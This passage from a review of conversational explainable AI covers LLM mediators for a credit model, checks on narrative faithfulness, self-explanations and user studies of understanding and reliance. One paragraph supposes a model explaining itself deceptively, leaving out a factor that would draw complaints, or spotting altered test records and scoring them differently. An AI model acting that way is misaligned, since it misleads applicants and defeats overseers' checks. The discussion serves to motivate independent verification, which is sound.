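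What a narrative omits has to be measured separately from what it gets wrong. *NEURON* (2026) describes a clinical system whose narratives covered 94.2 per cent of the total weight of the SHAP values. This figure does not show whether the narratives gave the direction of each feature's effect correctly, because a narrative that named every feature and reversed every direction would score 100 per cent.

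### Checking a reply before the applicant sees it

Because the correct answer is already in the program's memory, a mediator can check its own wording. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built such a check for SHAP narratives:

1. A language model writes a narrative about the four most important features.
2. A language model extracts the rank, direction and value that the narrative gives for each feature.
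3. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table and lists any mismatches.
4. The writer receives the list and revises the narrative. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the code finds no errors or the program reaches a limit.

He and Martens started from 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3, deliberately taken from the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. The directions were right for 95.8 per cent of features, the values for 99.0 per cent and the ranks for 90.0 per cent, yet 31 of the narratives contained at least one error. A narrative with four features has twelve items that can be wrong, so even a low error rate per item leads to a high one per narrative. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and extractor, only three narratives were still unfaithful at the end.

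More elaborate versions did worse. When another program component added instructions on how to fix each error, nine unfaithful narratives remained. When a further component suggested edits to improve the text's flow, the accuracy of the ranks fell on four of the five datasets. Editing for flow can undo a correction, for example by moving a sentence to where it reads more naturally.

The same check guides the revisions and produces the final count, so an error that the extractor misses would stay in the text and be left out of the count. He and Martens expect this to be rare, because an earlier validation found that a similar extractor raised false alarms but missed no errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a different extractor, checked 100 of its results by hand, and found 94 completely right.

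A conversation is harder to check than a narrative with a fixed format. The applicant may ask whether income matters more than loans, or what "credit use" means, and the reply may contain a comparison or a definition instead of a rank, direction and value. A bank could reduce the problem by having ordinary code write the sentence that contains the finding and the language model write only the text around it. The applicant would then get some of the fluency that raters liked, without the language model having a chance to reverse a sign.

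None of this checks the SHAP table itself, which He and Martens assume is faithful to the model. If the table gives the payment record −4, their program will make sure the applicant is told about it, even if that value is wrong.

### Leaving the judgement to the user

*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, like SimXAI, uses a language model that calls tools to examine an AI model. Its developers accept that a reply may not be helpful or correct, and they propose keeping a person involved so that the language model can try again until the answer is satisfactory.

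Nguyen and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of explaining a model's actual reasoning, because people will probably accept any plausible answer. A correct answer may also seem implausible if the model's reasoning is flawed. For the credit model, for example, "Your payment record made no difference" is true but surprising, so the applicant may well ask ECHO to try again.

Whether retrying helps depends on which replies users reject. Suppose that 90 per cent of replies are true, that users accept 40 per cent of the true ones and 80 per cent of the false ones, and that each retry is independent. The share of accepted replies that are false is then

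(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.08 / 0.44 = 0.18

The users' judgement has nearly doubled the error rate, from 10 to 18 per cent. If users instead accept 80 per cent of true replies and 40 per cent of false ones, the error rate falls to 5 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

Users can probably recognise some mistakes, such as an answer about the wrong feature, and a developer who knows the model well may catch subtler errors. But most of the errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues found sounded right. Lay people in the study by Feustel and colleagues tended to prefer the language model's replies even for SHAP values, where the experts found them least accurate. Applicants are therefore poorly placed to check the mediator's answers.

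Fluent text may also hide a problem with the prediction. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models explain forecasts of a household's electricity use, then asked language models to judge which forecasts were based on abnormal inputs. The explanations seemed to make the judges worse at this by making strange inputs sound reasonable. The judges stood in for lay readers, so the result is only a reason to run the same test with people.

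### When the explained model is a language model

A small credit-scoring network cannot answer questions about its score, but some of the models being explained can. Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model that reads the applicant's record as text and returns a score of 31. The applicant could then ask the model why it returned that score. The answer, called a self-explanation, takes one more reply and needs no explanation method, but the way the model generates text does not ensure that the answer matches the computation that produced the score.

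Some mediators for language models also use computed explanations. LLMCheckup (Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines interpretability tools with self-explanations. Nguyen and colleagues group it with the older systems that have separate components for interpreting questions, managing the dialogue and writing replies. KnowThyself (2025) has a similar structure. The language model Gemma 3 interprets most of each question and writes most of the reply, while several specialised components contain the explanation methods. A separate program compares the meaning of the question with descriptions of these components and runs the closest match. Nguyen and colleagues describe KnowThyself and ECHO as demonstrations without an evaluation, so there are no error rates to compare with SimXAI's.

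*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a more radical proposal, in which the explained model does the mediator's job itself. In this "agentic interpretability", the model estimates what the user knows and uses that estimate to help the user understand the model over several turns.

Kim and colleagues' main reason is that language models may come to use concepts that people do not yet have. A feature attribution can only assign numbers to features that people have already named. This hardly matters when the features are six facts about a borrower, but if a model finds a new pattern in protein structures or chess positions, people might have to learn the pattern from the model before they could ask about it. A conversation could teach it by starting from what the user already understands.

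They also acknowledge that a conversation may leave out things that a full inspection of the model would find. Conversations are also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies shape the model's next reply. If a user comes to understand the model, researchers have to work out how much of that understanding came from the method and how much from the user's questions.

### How well models explain themselves

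Evidence from small language models gives reason to doubt their descriptions of their own behaviour. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* compares language models' descriptions of how they use financial features with SHAP values computed on the same models. In some cases, the description gave a feature a positive effect when the SHAP values showed a strongly negative one. For Gemma 2 9B, agreement averaged 50.0 per cent, and 57.2 per cent when researchers also asked for a rationale, both close to what guessing between "positive" and "negative" would achieve.

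According to the paper, the language model bases its self-explanations on the names of the features. A feature called "late payments" sounds harmful, so the model reports that it lowered the prediction, whatever its actual effect. The general chatbot made the same mistake about the applicant's 31, but here the model is wrong about itself. A mismatch with SHAP does not prove a self-explanation false, because SHAP depends on how the program handles absent features. But self-explanations that often contradict the measured effects are not a safe basis for a decision.

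Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether explanations help predict what a language model will do. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Another language model, acting as judge, then predicted each one's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Some explanations came from an attribution method that finds the most influential parts of the passage, and others came from the model itself. The table gives the increase in correct predictions, in percentage points:

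| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

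An applicant who asks "Why?" after seeing a score gets a self-explanation written after the answer. Such explanations helped very little. A template that quoted the most influential sentence was three to five times as useful. Rewording the attribution removed most of that benefit, perhaps because the rewriter had to fit everything into one concise sentence, while the template quoted its evidence in full.

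The step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that produced it. Hong and Roth also gave the judge Llama's reasoning when the judge was predicting the other two models' answers. The average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when the judge was predicting Llama's own answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the question. The remaining 6 points or so may reflect something specific to Llama.

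Predicting answers is also a different test from faithfulness, because reasoning could help the judge and still leave out what decided the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of highlights that improve users' results while misstating what the model relied on. The models in these studies were also small, with at most nine billion parameters. Larger ones may describe themselves better, just as the larger models were better at reporting SHAP values, but these studies did not test that.

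### A separate mediator or the model itself

The choice between a separate mediator and self-explanation depends partly on access. A mediator with access to the bank's language model can change the record, rerun the model and, if the bank allows it, measure how the model's internal values respond. This gives the applicant a result that does not rely on the model's description of itself. That description might contain information about the model's processing that such tests miss, and the extra benefit of Llama's reasoning for predicting Llama is consistent with this. But the applicant could not tell such information from a familiar explanation that the model had made up.

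A separate mediator also isn't necessarily independent of the model it explains. If the mediator uses a language model trained on similar text, both may associate a "critical" credit history with a worse borrower. The mediator could then confirm a false account from the explained model because of this shared assumption. The independent check comes from the computed results and the code that compares them with the reply.

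Self-explanation takes much less computation than SHAP, which needs many runs of the explained model. Each run of a large language model takes far more computation than a run of a small network, so a bank with many customers might reasonably compute a full attribution only for refusals or disputed scores. A single what-if question takes one run, which is practical with either kind of model.

The strongest reason for a separate mediator is that the model being explained may give misleading answers. Kim and colleagues say that agentic interpretability is less suitable for high-stakes situations in which the model might be deceptive. Even without a hidden plan of its own, a model that the bank has instructed to keep refused customers calm might mention the applicant's open loans and leave out a factor that would cause complaints. A separate mediator can still find that factor's effect by changing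 it and rerunning the model. This protection would weaken if the model detected that the altered records were tests and scored them differently. It would disappear if the bank gave the mediator the same instruction, so a disputed decision may need a mediator that someone other than the bank controls.

The two approaches can work together if the mediator treats a self-explanation as a hypothesis to test, like any other candidate explanation. If the self-explanation is that missed payments lowered the applicant's score, the mediator can change the payment history, rerun the bank's language model, and tell the applicant the result. A claim such as "I weighed your debts against your income" cannot be tested this way because it does not predict how any particular change would affect the score. The mediator should present such a claim only as the model's own account, or leave it out.

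## Whether dialogue improves understanding more than a static display

An applicant might learn as much about the credit model from a good chart as from a mediator, even if everything the mediator says is true. Only a few researchers have compared dialogue with a static display, and some of their measures of understanding give stronger evidence than others.

### Six measures of understanding

The common measures run roughly from weakest to strongest:

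| Measure | A question for the applicant | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Did you like using this? | People would use it again | Whether they learned anything |
| Self-rated understanding | How well do you understand your 31? | People feel that they understand | Whether they do |
| Questions with the tool open | Which fact lowered your score most? | People can find and read the explanation | Whether they can apply it later |
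| Simulation task | What would the model give this other customer? | People can predict the model | Whether they know why it behaves that way |
| Finding errors | Where does the model go wrong? | People know the model's weak points | Whether they act on that knowledge |
| Decisions | Which change will you make? | People choose better | Whether understanding was the cause |

A bank has good reason to care whether applicants are satisfied with the mediator, because those who dislike it will stop using it. But an applicant might be satisfied when told that missed payments were the reason, whether or not they affected the prediction.

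Self-ratings are also a weak measure of understanding. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) asked 120 people to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers from explanations of their predictions. Before anyone received help, people who saw explanations from a method called Grad-CAM chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 38 per cent for those who saw LIME explanations. Yet the LIME users rated their understanding slightly higher, at 4.3 out of 7 against 4.1.

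When people answer questions with the tool open, as in the test of SimXAI, they can get full marks by copying what is on the screen.

In a simulation task, people predict the model's output on new cases without seeing its explanations. In 2024, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, used this task to measure what they call functional understanding, which means knowing how a system will behave and not how it works inside. The task has a weakness, because people can often guess. Somebody who has never seen the credit model might still predict that a customer with a high income and no debts will score well. Researchers therefore need to test people before the explanation as well as after it, and compare the improvements:

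gain from dialogue = (after − before, with dialogue) − (after − before, with the static display)

If the dialogue group improves from 60 to 75 per cent correct and the static group from 60 to 70, dialogue accounts for only 5 points of the dialogue group's 15-point gain.

An applicant could predict the model's outputs perfectly and still not notice that it is odd for the model to ignore the payment record. Asking people to find the model's errors tests whether they notice such problems. People's decisions matter most, but they can improve for reasons unrelated to the explanation. For example, people who see the true outcome after each attempt will get better with practice, even if they learn nothing about the model.

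### TalkToModel against a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with Explainer Dashboard, a popular open-source display that puts different explanations under different tabs. Forty-five healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals answered questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Everybody used both systems, with five questions for one and five similar questions for the other. The researchers randomised the order and gave a tutorial on each system. The bottom row of the table follows from multiplying the two above it:

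| Result | Healthcare workers: dashboard | Healthcare workers: TalkToModel | Professionals: dashboard | Professionals: TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

Extra time cannot explain these large differences, because the median answer took 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. The professionals' preferences also had little to do with their performance. They made no mistakes on the questions they answered with TalkToModel, but only seven of the 13 said they would be more likely to use it in future. One said they would almost always rather look at the data and reach their own conclusion.

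However, participants had the tools open throughout, so the experiment shows that they found answers more easily, not that they understood the diabetes model better afterwards. Much of the difference also came from two questions about which features mattered most for one patient. With the dashboard, people had to open the right tab, select that patient and then rank the features. The healthcare workers gave about 57 wrong answers with the dashboard, 27 of them on these two questions. Correcting those 27 would have raised their accuracy on answered questions from 66 to 82 per cent, closing more than half of the gap between the two tools.

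A later study, *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), points to the same fault in the dashboard. It compared Explainer Dashboard with the Explainability Assistant, this time using a model of heart disease. Both systems gave access to the same model, SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if calculations. Only five of the ten participants, all of whom had healthcare backgrounds, passed the quality checks, so the results can illustrate problems but not show how common they are.

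All five participants correctly reported one patient's prediction and the effect of changing one feature, whichever system they used. When asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients, which was shown in a neighbouring panel. Two of them noticed that the question could refer to either feature. An applicant could similarly mistake the bank's general ranking of features for the reasons behind the 31. Conversation avoids this mistake because the assistant answers about the person under discussion, but a dashboard could also avoid it by hiding the general ranking whenever a user selects one customer.

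The assistant also confused one participant. When Barbu and colleagues asked participants to describe the model, this person described the language model that ran the chat instead of the model that predicted heart disease. All three participants interviewed wanted one tool that combined the conversation with the dashboard.

### Predicting the model without its explanations

The experiment by Mindlin and colleagues comes closer to testing what people remember. A model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and participants went through three phases:

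1. They predicted the result for ten people, using only their own intuition.
2. They went through ten rounds of learning. In each round they made a prediction about a person, saw the model's prediction and its explanations, and then predicted the result for a slightly altered version of that person.
3. They returned to the ten people from the initial test and predicted what the model would say about each, with no explanations available.

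One group read all the explanations in a static report. The other group chose from a menu of seven questions, such as which attributes had the biggest impact, and the answers appeared in a chat window. Both groups could get the same explanations, which included attributions, counterfactuals and the effects of changing one feature at a time.

The groups did about equally well on the initial test, and the interactive group did better on the final one (*U* = 998, *p* = 0.004). This *U* means that if each of the 53 people in the interactive group is compared with each of the 54 in the static group, the person from the interactive group did better in about 65 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. If the scores had a roughly normal distribution, that would be a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations. The reported *p*-value fits a test for a difference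 in one direction only. A test in both directions would give about 0.007, which is still strong evidence against chance.

The same experiment, however, found no significant difference between the groups on the tests during the learning phase, in how well participants thought they understood the model, or in their confidence. The learning tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since each case closely resembled one that participants had just seen explained. Still, the effect appeared in only one of the two objective tests, so it needs to be replicated.

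The exclusions are another reason for caution. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed 107. To catch inattentive participants, they added a meaningless attribute called "Work Life Balance" and removed anyone who used it to justify choices in the final test. The groups had received different treatment by then, so the removals could understate or exaggerate the menu's benefit, depending on whether the long report or the menu led more people to rely on the attribute.

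The finding may also not carry over to the applicant's credit record, because loans, income and credit use are all numbers. In an earlier trial with 80 computer science students, Mindlin and colleagues used a diabetes model whose features were all numbers, and the students struggled to remember the thresholds. The researchers then switched to the income data because most of its features are categories, such as occupation.

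Most importantly for mediators, nobody in this experiment typed a question. The interactive group benefited from choosing what to see and when, which a web page with seven expandable headings would also allow. The paper's conclusion that the results confirm the effectiveness of "dialogue-based explanations over static ones" is true only if clicking on a menu counts as dialogue.

The choice of questions may also matter. The people who did best tended to begin with the most important features and then explore the effect of changing single features. In the published paper, asking about single features correlated with the final score (0.51). An earlier preprint by Mindlin and colleagues reported no significant correlation with the type of question, so this result seems to depend on how they analysed the data. Even a reliable correlation could arise because keen participants both ask more and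 learn more. Both the best and worst performers rated the answers about changing single features as the least useful, although the best performers used them heavily.

### Talking to an expert and talking to a chatbot

Zhang and colleagues tested free conversation, but with a person in place of the mediator. Participants had to say which of three image classifiers would be most accurate on other images, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The classifiers were right about 84, 72 and 57 per cent of the time. All three gave the same label to each of five test images and differed only in their explanations, which highlighted the parts of the image that each classifier had relied on.

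Half of the participants then discussed an explanation with what they believed was an AI system, but a human expert was typing the replies. The other half read the explanation alone for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations. Everyone then retook the same test.

Two years later, researchers from the same group at Nanyang Technological University repeated the experiment with real chatbots. This was the test of EMCEE and LLaVA-1.5 in *Conversational Explanations*, whose control group read for 15 minutes. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after:

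| Explanation method | Reading (2023) | Human expert (2023) | Reading (2025) | LLaVA-1.5 (2025) | EMCEE (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 37 → 40 | 38 → 53 | 36 → 32 | 36 → 44 | 36 → 52 |
| Grad-CAM | 81 → 79 | 82 → 92 | 80 → 84 | 76 → 84 | 80 → 92 |
| Integrated Gradients | not tested | not tested | 20 → 24 | 24 → 28 | 20 → 44 |
| SHAP | not tested | not tested | 44 → 48 | 48 → 60 | 48 → 80 |

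For both LIME and Grad-CAM, people who talked to an expert improved by 12 percentage points more than the readers did, or 0.6 of an extra correct answer per person on a five-question test. On the two methods that both studies used, EMCEE's users improved about as much as the people who had talked to an expert.

The individual figures for 2025 are imprecise, because only five people in each group saw each explanation method and a single answer changes a figure by 4 points. Combining the answers for all methods gives 100 per group. After the session, the readers had two more correct answers than before, the LLaVA-1.5 group had eight more, and the EMCEE group had 21 more. The improvements differed significantly between groups.

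The LLaVA-1.5 results suggest that conversation can raise people's opinion of their understanding faster than it raises the understanding itself. LLaVA-1.5 users' self-ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points out of 7, compared with 1.3 for EMCEE users. Their gain in felt understanding was therefore about three fifths of the EMCEE users' gain, while their gain in correct answers was about two fifths. This evidence is only tentative because each group had 20 people.

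It is also unclear how well the test measures people's understanding of a model. The researchers picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations. For a photograph of a cat, a sensible explanation might highlight the cat's head and body rather than the background. Participants could therefore succeed by learning to choose whichever explanation looked most sensible. This strategy would fail with an accurate classifier that relied on something unexpected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are not always faithful and say they were testing only whether people could read them.

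The readers had as much time as the people who talked to an expert, but less information. Those who talked mostly asked about basic ideas in machine learning and how the explanation methods worked. In 2025, 87 of the 358 questions were general, such as what a deep learning model is, and 168 were about the explanation on the screen, such as what the colours meant. Readers with the same questions had nobody to ask, but a short glossary and a better caption might have given them much of the same benefit.

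### A null result with 42 people

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave their control group that kind of help. Participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. The model made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. All participants saw its predictions and a chart of how each feature affected them. One group could also question an assistant based on a language model, while the control group had a page of written questions and answers on the topics the assistant was designed to handle.

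Participants practised on 16 cases and saw how accurate they and the model had been. They then made predictions on new cases without any assistance, and answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong. The experiment therefore used three of the stronger measures:

| Measure | Assistant | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |
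| Questions about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where the model errs | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, and they did not differ significantly on any measure. However, a sample of 42 people is too small to establish that written answers are as good as a conversation.

For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is approximately

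2.8 × √(2/n)

The 2.8 combines the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance (1.96) with the 80 per cent chance of reaching it (0.84). If the groups had 21 people each, the smallest effect with that chance of reaching significance would be 0.86 standard deviations, or about 0.9 after a correction for small samples. Few teaching methods have such a large effect. Even the human experts' advantage over plain reading was only about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations on the final test. The gap between the groups in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment was about 0.55. If the assistant had helped by that much, a study of this size would have missed it about six times in ten.

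The results are consistent with a wide range of true effects. On the questions about how the model works, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 standard deviations in favour of the written answers to about 0.8 in favour of the assistant. On the rental predictions, the assistant could be anywhere from 10 rentals better to 15 worse. Kruschel and colleagues say they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the effect they observed was small. But the observed effect could easily be small by chance, and a larger sample would help show whether it was.

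Participants also used the assistant only modestly. If half had ignored it and the other half had gained 0.6 standard deviations, the average gain would have been 0.3. The charts may also have left little to explain, because the researchers chose a type of model whose workings the charts show in full.

Beating the model does not show that either kind of help worked, because the experiment had no group without assistance. Participants saw their errors during practice, and most people already know that fewer people cycle in a storm, so practice and common sense could also explain the result. Kruschel and colleagues present the experiment as a trial of their method and plan to add a group without assistance to the full study.

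### How the literature describes these results

Few studies compare dialogue with a static display. The broadest survey of the field is *Beyond One-Shot Explanations*, a 2024 systematic review of dialogue-based explanation by Mindlin and six colleagues. According to Barbu and colleagues, it notes that researchers rarely compare a dialogue with anything other than another dialogue. Mindlin and colleagues also cite it as showing that most studies collect opinions and few measure what users understand.

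More recent work often has the same gaps. Nguyen and colleagues' test of SimXAI compared two conversational systems. Barbu and colleagues describe a study in which 30 healthcare professionals said that conversation with a diabetes system helped them understand the model's assessments, but the study did not include a dashboard with the same explanations.

Papers also tend to simplify one another's findings. Kruschel and colleagues cite the TalkToModel and Mindlin experiments, together with a 2025 study of reliance by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, as early evidence that dialogue leads to faster answers and higher objective understanding and trust. TalkToModel's users were faster, but they had the tool open while answering. Mindlin and colleagues found higher understanding on only one of two objective tests, and their users chose from a menu. Mindlin and colleagues in turn understate the TalkToModel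 evaluation by describing it as relying on qualitative feedback, although Slack and colleagues measured accuracy and time. A reader who knew these experiments only from later papers could greatly overestimate or underestimate the case for dialogue.

Research on explanations outside this field is also mixed. Mindlin and colleagues cite one study in which interactive explanations improved understanding but took longer and left people less satisfied, and another in which explanations that adapted to the user did not consistently work better than non-adaptive ones.

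### What else could have produced the gains

People who talk to a mediator may learn more because they spend longer on the explanation, receive more information, choose what to look at, or ask questions in their own words and get replies that fit. Only the last of these requires a conversation. The experiments that favoured the interactive system rule out different causes:

| Comparison | More time? | More information? | Choosing what to see? | Asking in one's own words? |
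|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | no, dialogue was faster | unlikely | unlikely, both systems allowed it | possible |
| Mindlin and colleagues | possible | no | possible | no, they used a menu |
| Zhang and colleagues | no, equal on average | possible | possible | possible |
| *Conversational Explanations* | no, equal on average | possible | possible | possible |

Mindlin and colleagues report a median time of 26 minutes for the whole study but don't give times for each group. If people spent longer on the menu than on the report, the extra time alone might explain the difference. In the Explanation Navigator experiment, the chat groups did spend longer than people who saw only an explanation.

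The form of the explanation may also matter, because a chatbot answers in sentences whereas most dashboards use charts. Barbu and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 63 surgeons and physicians rated explanations in a format designed for clinicians higher than raw SHAP charts for acceptance, trust and usability. These ratings don't measure understanding, but they suggest that researchers should compare a conversation with well-written text as well as with a chart.

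### An experiment that would separate the causes

A bank could separate these causes by randomly assigning applicants to five groups. All the groups would get explanations of the same scores, in the same wording wherever possible:

| Group | What people receive |
|---|---|
| Report | A static page with the attribution, counterfactual and ICE curves, each described in words |
| Report with answers | The same page, plus written answers to questions that earlier users asked |
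| Menu | The same material, one answer at a time, when people click on a question |
| Replay | The transcript of another person's conversation about the same scores |
| Dialogue | A typed conversation with the mediator |

The difference between the two report groups would show the effect of more information. Comparing the menu with the longer report would show whether choosing what to see helps. Comparing the dialogue with the menu would show what people gain from asking in their own words and following up. Each person in the replay group would read the same replies as someone in the dialogue group. If the replay group learned just as much, the value would lie in the replies rather than in taking part. To measure the effect of time, the bank could give half of each group 10 minutes and the other half 20.

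Before and after the session, participants would predict the model's scores without help, using different but equally difficult sets of customers. They would also look for features that the model handles strangely, such as the payment record it ignores. Each participant would then choose a set of changes to raise the 31 to 50, and the bank would run the model to check whether they worked. A second test a month later would measure how much participants remembered. The researchers would have to set the rules for excluding participants before the study and apply them without looking at the final test.

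Kruschel and colleagues' planned study would partly address whether dialogue improves understanding more than a static display. They intend to vary the charts, the feedback and the type of help, and to compare a conversation, written answers and no help. They also plan to use records of the conversations to see whether people who engage more learn differently.

To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, the formula gives about 175 people per group, or 875 across five groups. Correcting for several comparisons would raise the number. This sample would be much larger than in any of the studies above, but not especially expensive. Mindlin and colleagues spent £1,206 on 200 people recruited online, and at that rate 875 people would cost about £5,300. Longer sessions and a second test would add to the cost.

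### Simulated users

Researchers could save even this money by having a language model play the applicant. The simulated applicant would read the report or question the mediator, then take the same tests. A developer could run thousands of these sessions overnight and compare many versions of a mediator before involving any people. Robrecht and colleagues similarly tested SNAPE-PM with simulated listeners, and Hong and Roth used a language model in place of a person to predict other models' answers.

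A language model used in place of human participants probably would not learn as people do. Many people in the image classifier studies had to ask what a deep learning model was. A language model already has that information, and instructing it to act as if it didn't may change its questions without removing the knowledge it uses in the test. It can also read a long report without getting tired or skipping a panel. If dialogue helps people mainly by sparing them material they don't need, simulated users would underestimate the benefit. They could also overestimate it, for instance if another language model's replies are easier for them to process than a chart.

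Researchers could test whether simulated users can substitute for real ones by rerunning finished experiments with them. Good substitutes would confuse the dashboard's general ranking with the reasons for one patient's prediction, as all five of Barbu and colleagues' participants did. They would do little better than chance with LIME explanations and much better with Grad-CAM, and would improve more after talking to EMCEE than to LLaVA-1.5. They would also have to predict the results of new experiments, because the language model's training data may include reports of the old ones. Until simulated users pass such tests, developers can reasonably use them to find questions that a mediator misinterprets or replies that contradict each other, but not to estimate how much a real applicant will understand.

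## How dialogue affects trust and reliance on the AI

A mediator can faithfully explain a wrong prediction. Suppose a loan officer receives the model's score of 31 as advice to refuse the applicant's request. The mediator truthfully reports that the five open loans lowered the score most. If the applicant would have repaid the money, refusing is still a mistake, and a clear explanation may make the officer more likely to refuse.

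Trust is the officer's attitude towards the model, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the officer's behaviour, in this case whether they follow the model's advice.

### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance, as *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) defines it, means relying on the AI when it is right and on yourself when it is not. People can miss this in two ways:

| | Officer follows the model | Officer overrules the model |
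|---|---|---|
| Model is right | appropriate reliance | under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | over-reliance | appropriate self-reliance |

Mathur and Desai worry that fluent explanations tailored to the conversation encourage too much trust, while poorly tailored ones may lead people to trust a system too little and stop using it.

To measure reliance, researchers often ask people for a decision before showing them the advice, then let them change it. An officer who already wanted to refuse the applicant would have refused anyway, so the most informative cases are those where the initial decision differs from the advice. Aishwarya (2023), in *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, a master's thesis, sets out the usual formulas:

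- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions
- Switch fraction = switches to the advice / all initial disagreements
- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / initial disagreements in which the advice was right
- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) = right decisions kept / initial disagreements in which the advice was wrong
- Accuracy with initial disagreement = correct final decisions after disagreeing / all initial disagreements

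Suppose the officer initially disagrees with the model about ten applicants, and the model is right about six of them. The officer switches in five of those six cases and in three of the four where the model is wrong. RAIR is 5/6, or 83 per cent, but RSR is only 1/4, or 25 per cent. The officer makes six correct decisions out of ten, the same number as if they had always followed the model. RAIR alone doesn't show this, because someone who always follows the advice gets a perfect RAIR.

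Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust and reliance suit some simple situations but miss much of what makes AI useful or useless to doctors. The same is true at a bank, where an officer might read the explanation, notice that two of the five loans are already paid off, and correct the record. That officer has used the model well without following or overruling its original advice.

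### Loan decisions with and without a mediator

The most direct test of a mediator's effect on reliance used a task close to the officer's. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people recruited online to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants saw eleven facts about each applicant, decided alone, and then made a final decision with the model's advice. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right about seven of the ten. In a pilot, 20 people without advice got about 60 per cent right.

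The five groups differed in what came with the advice:

| Group | Help with the advice | People | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 61 | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | Five explanation methods under separate tabs | 61 | 34 minutes |
| Button chat | The same methods, chosen by clicking through a scripted conversation | 62 | 52 minutes |
| ECXAI | The button chat, adapted to the user's own reasons | 61 | 45 minutes |
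| Language-model agent | The same methods, through typed conversation with GPT-4 | 61 | 62 minutes |

After their initial decision, all participants named the three features that had influenced them most. ECXAI, short for "evaluative conversational XAI", used this list to steer the conversation. If a participant had named income, it would offer to show how income affects the model's predictions, or point out how the participant's reasons compared with the model's. He and colleagues hoped this would make people think more critically about the advice.

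They preregistered their hypotheses for the four original groups, committing to them before collecting the data. The agent group was a follow-up outside this plan. Aishwarya's thesis of July 2023 has only the four original groups, with 245 people, the same group sizes and the same reliance figures, so it appears to be an earlier report of the same data, not a replication. The agent group's absence from the thesis suggests that it was added later, so its members may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have prevented.

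The results, in per cent, were as follows:

| Measure | Control | Dashboard | Button chat | ECXAI | Agent | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62 | 65 | 67 | 64 | 63 | none |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 46 | 50 | 52 | 55 | 42 | none |
| Agreement fraction | 74 | 86 | 89 | 85 | 89 | control below all others |
| Switch fraction | 31 | 57 | 58 | 57 | 57 | control below all others |
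| RAIR | 35 | 50 | 60 | 52 | 48 | control below button chat |
| RSR | 57 | 29 | 23 | 26 | 11 | control above all others; dashboard above agent |

All the explanation interfaces made people follow the model more, and people who had them were more likely to abandon a right decision for wrong advice. The agent made this worse, and its RSR of 11 per cent was the only reliance result on which a conversational interface differed significantly from the dashboard. The button chat had the highest accuracy and RAIR, but its lead over the dashboard could be due to chance. ECXAI did not differ significantly from the plain button chat.

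The RSR figures need care, because the model was wrong only three times. Each person's RSR rests on at most three decisions, and anyone who initially agreed with all the wrong advice has no RSR at all. The averages for accuracy and agreement cover all ten decisions and allow a sturdier check. The agent's users departed from the advice in 11 per cent of decisions, and their accuracy was 7 points below the model's 70 per cent. Departing from right advice loses accuracy and departing from wrong advice gains it, so 9 of those 11 points must have been departures from right advice and only 2 from wrong advice. The same calculation for every group gives:

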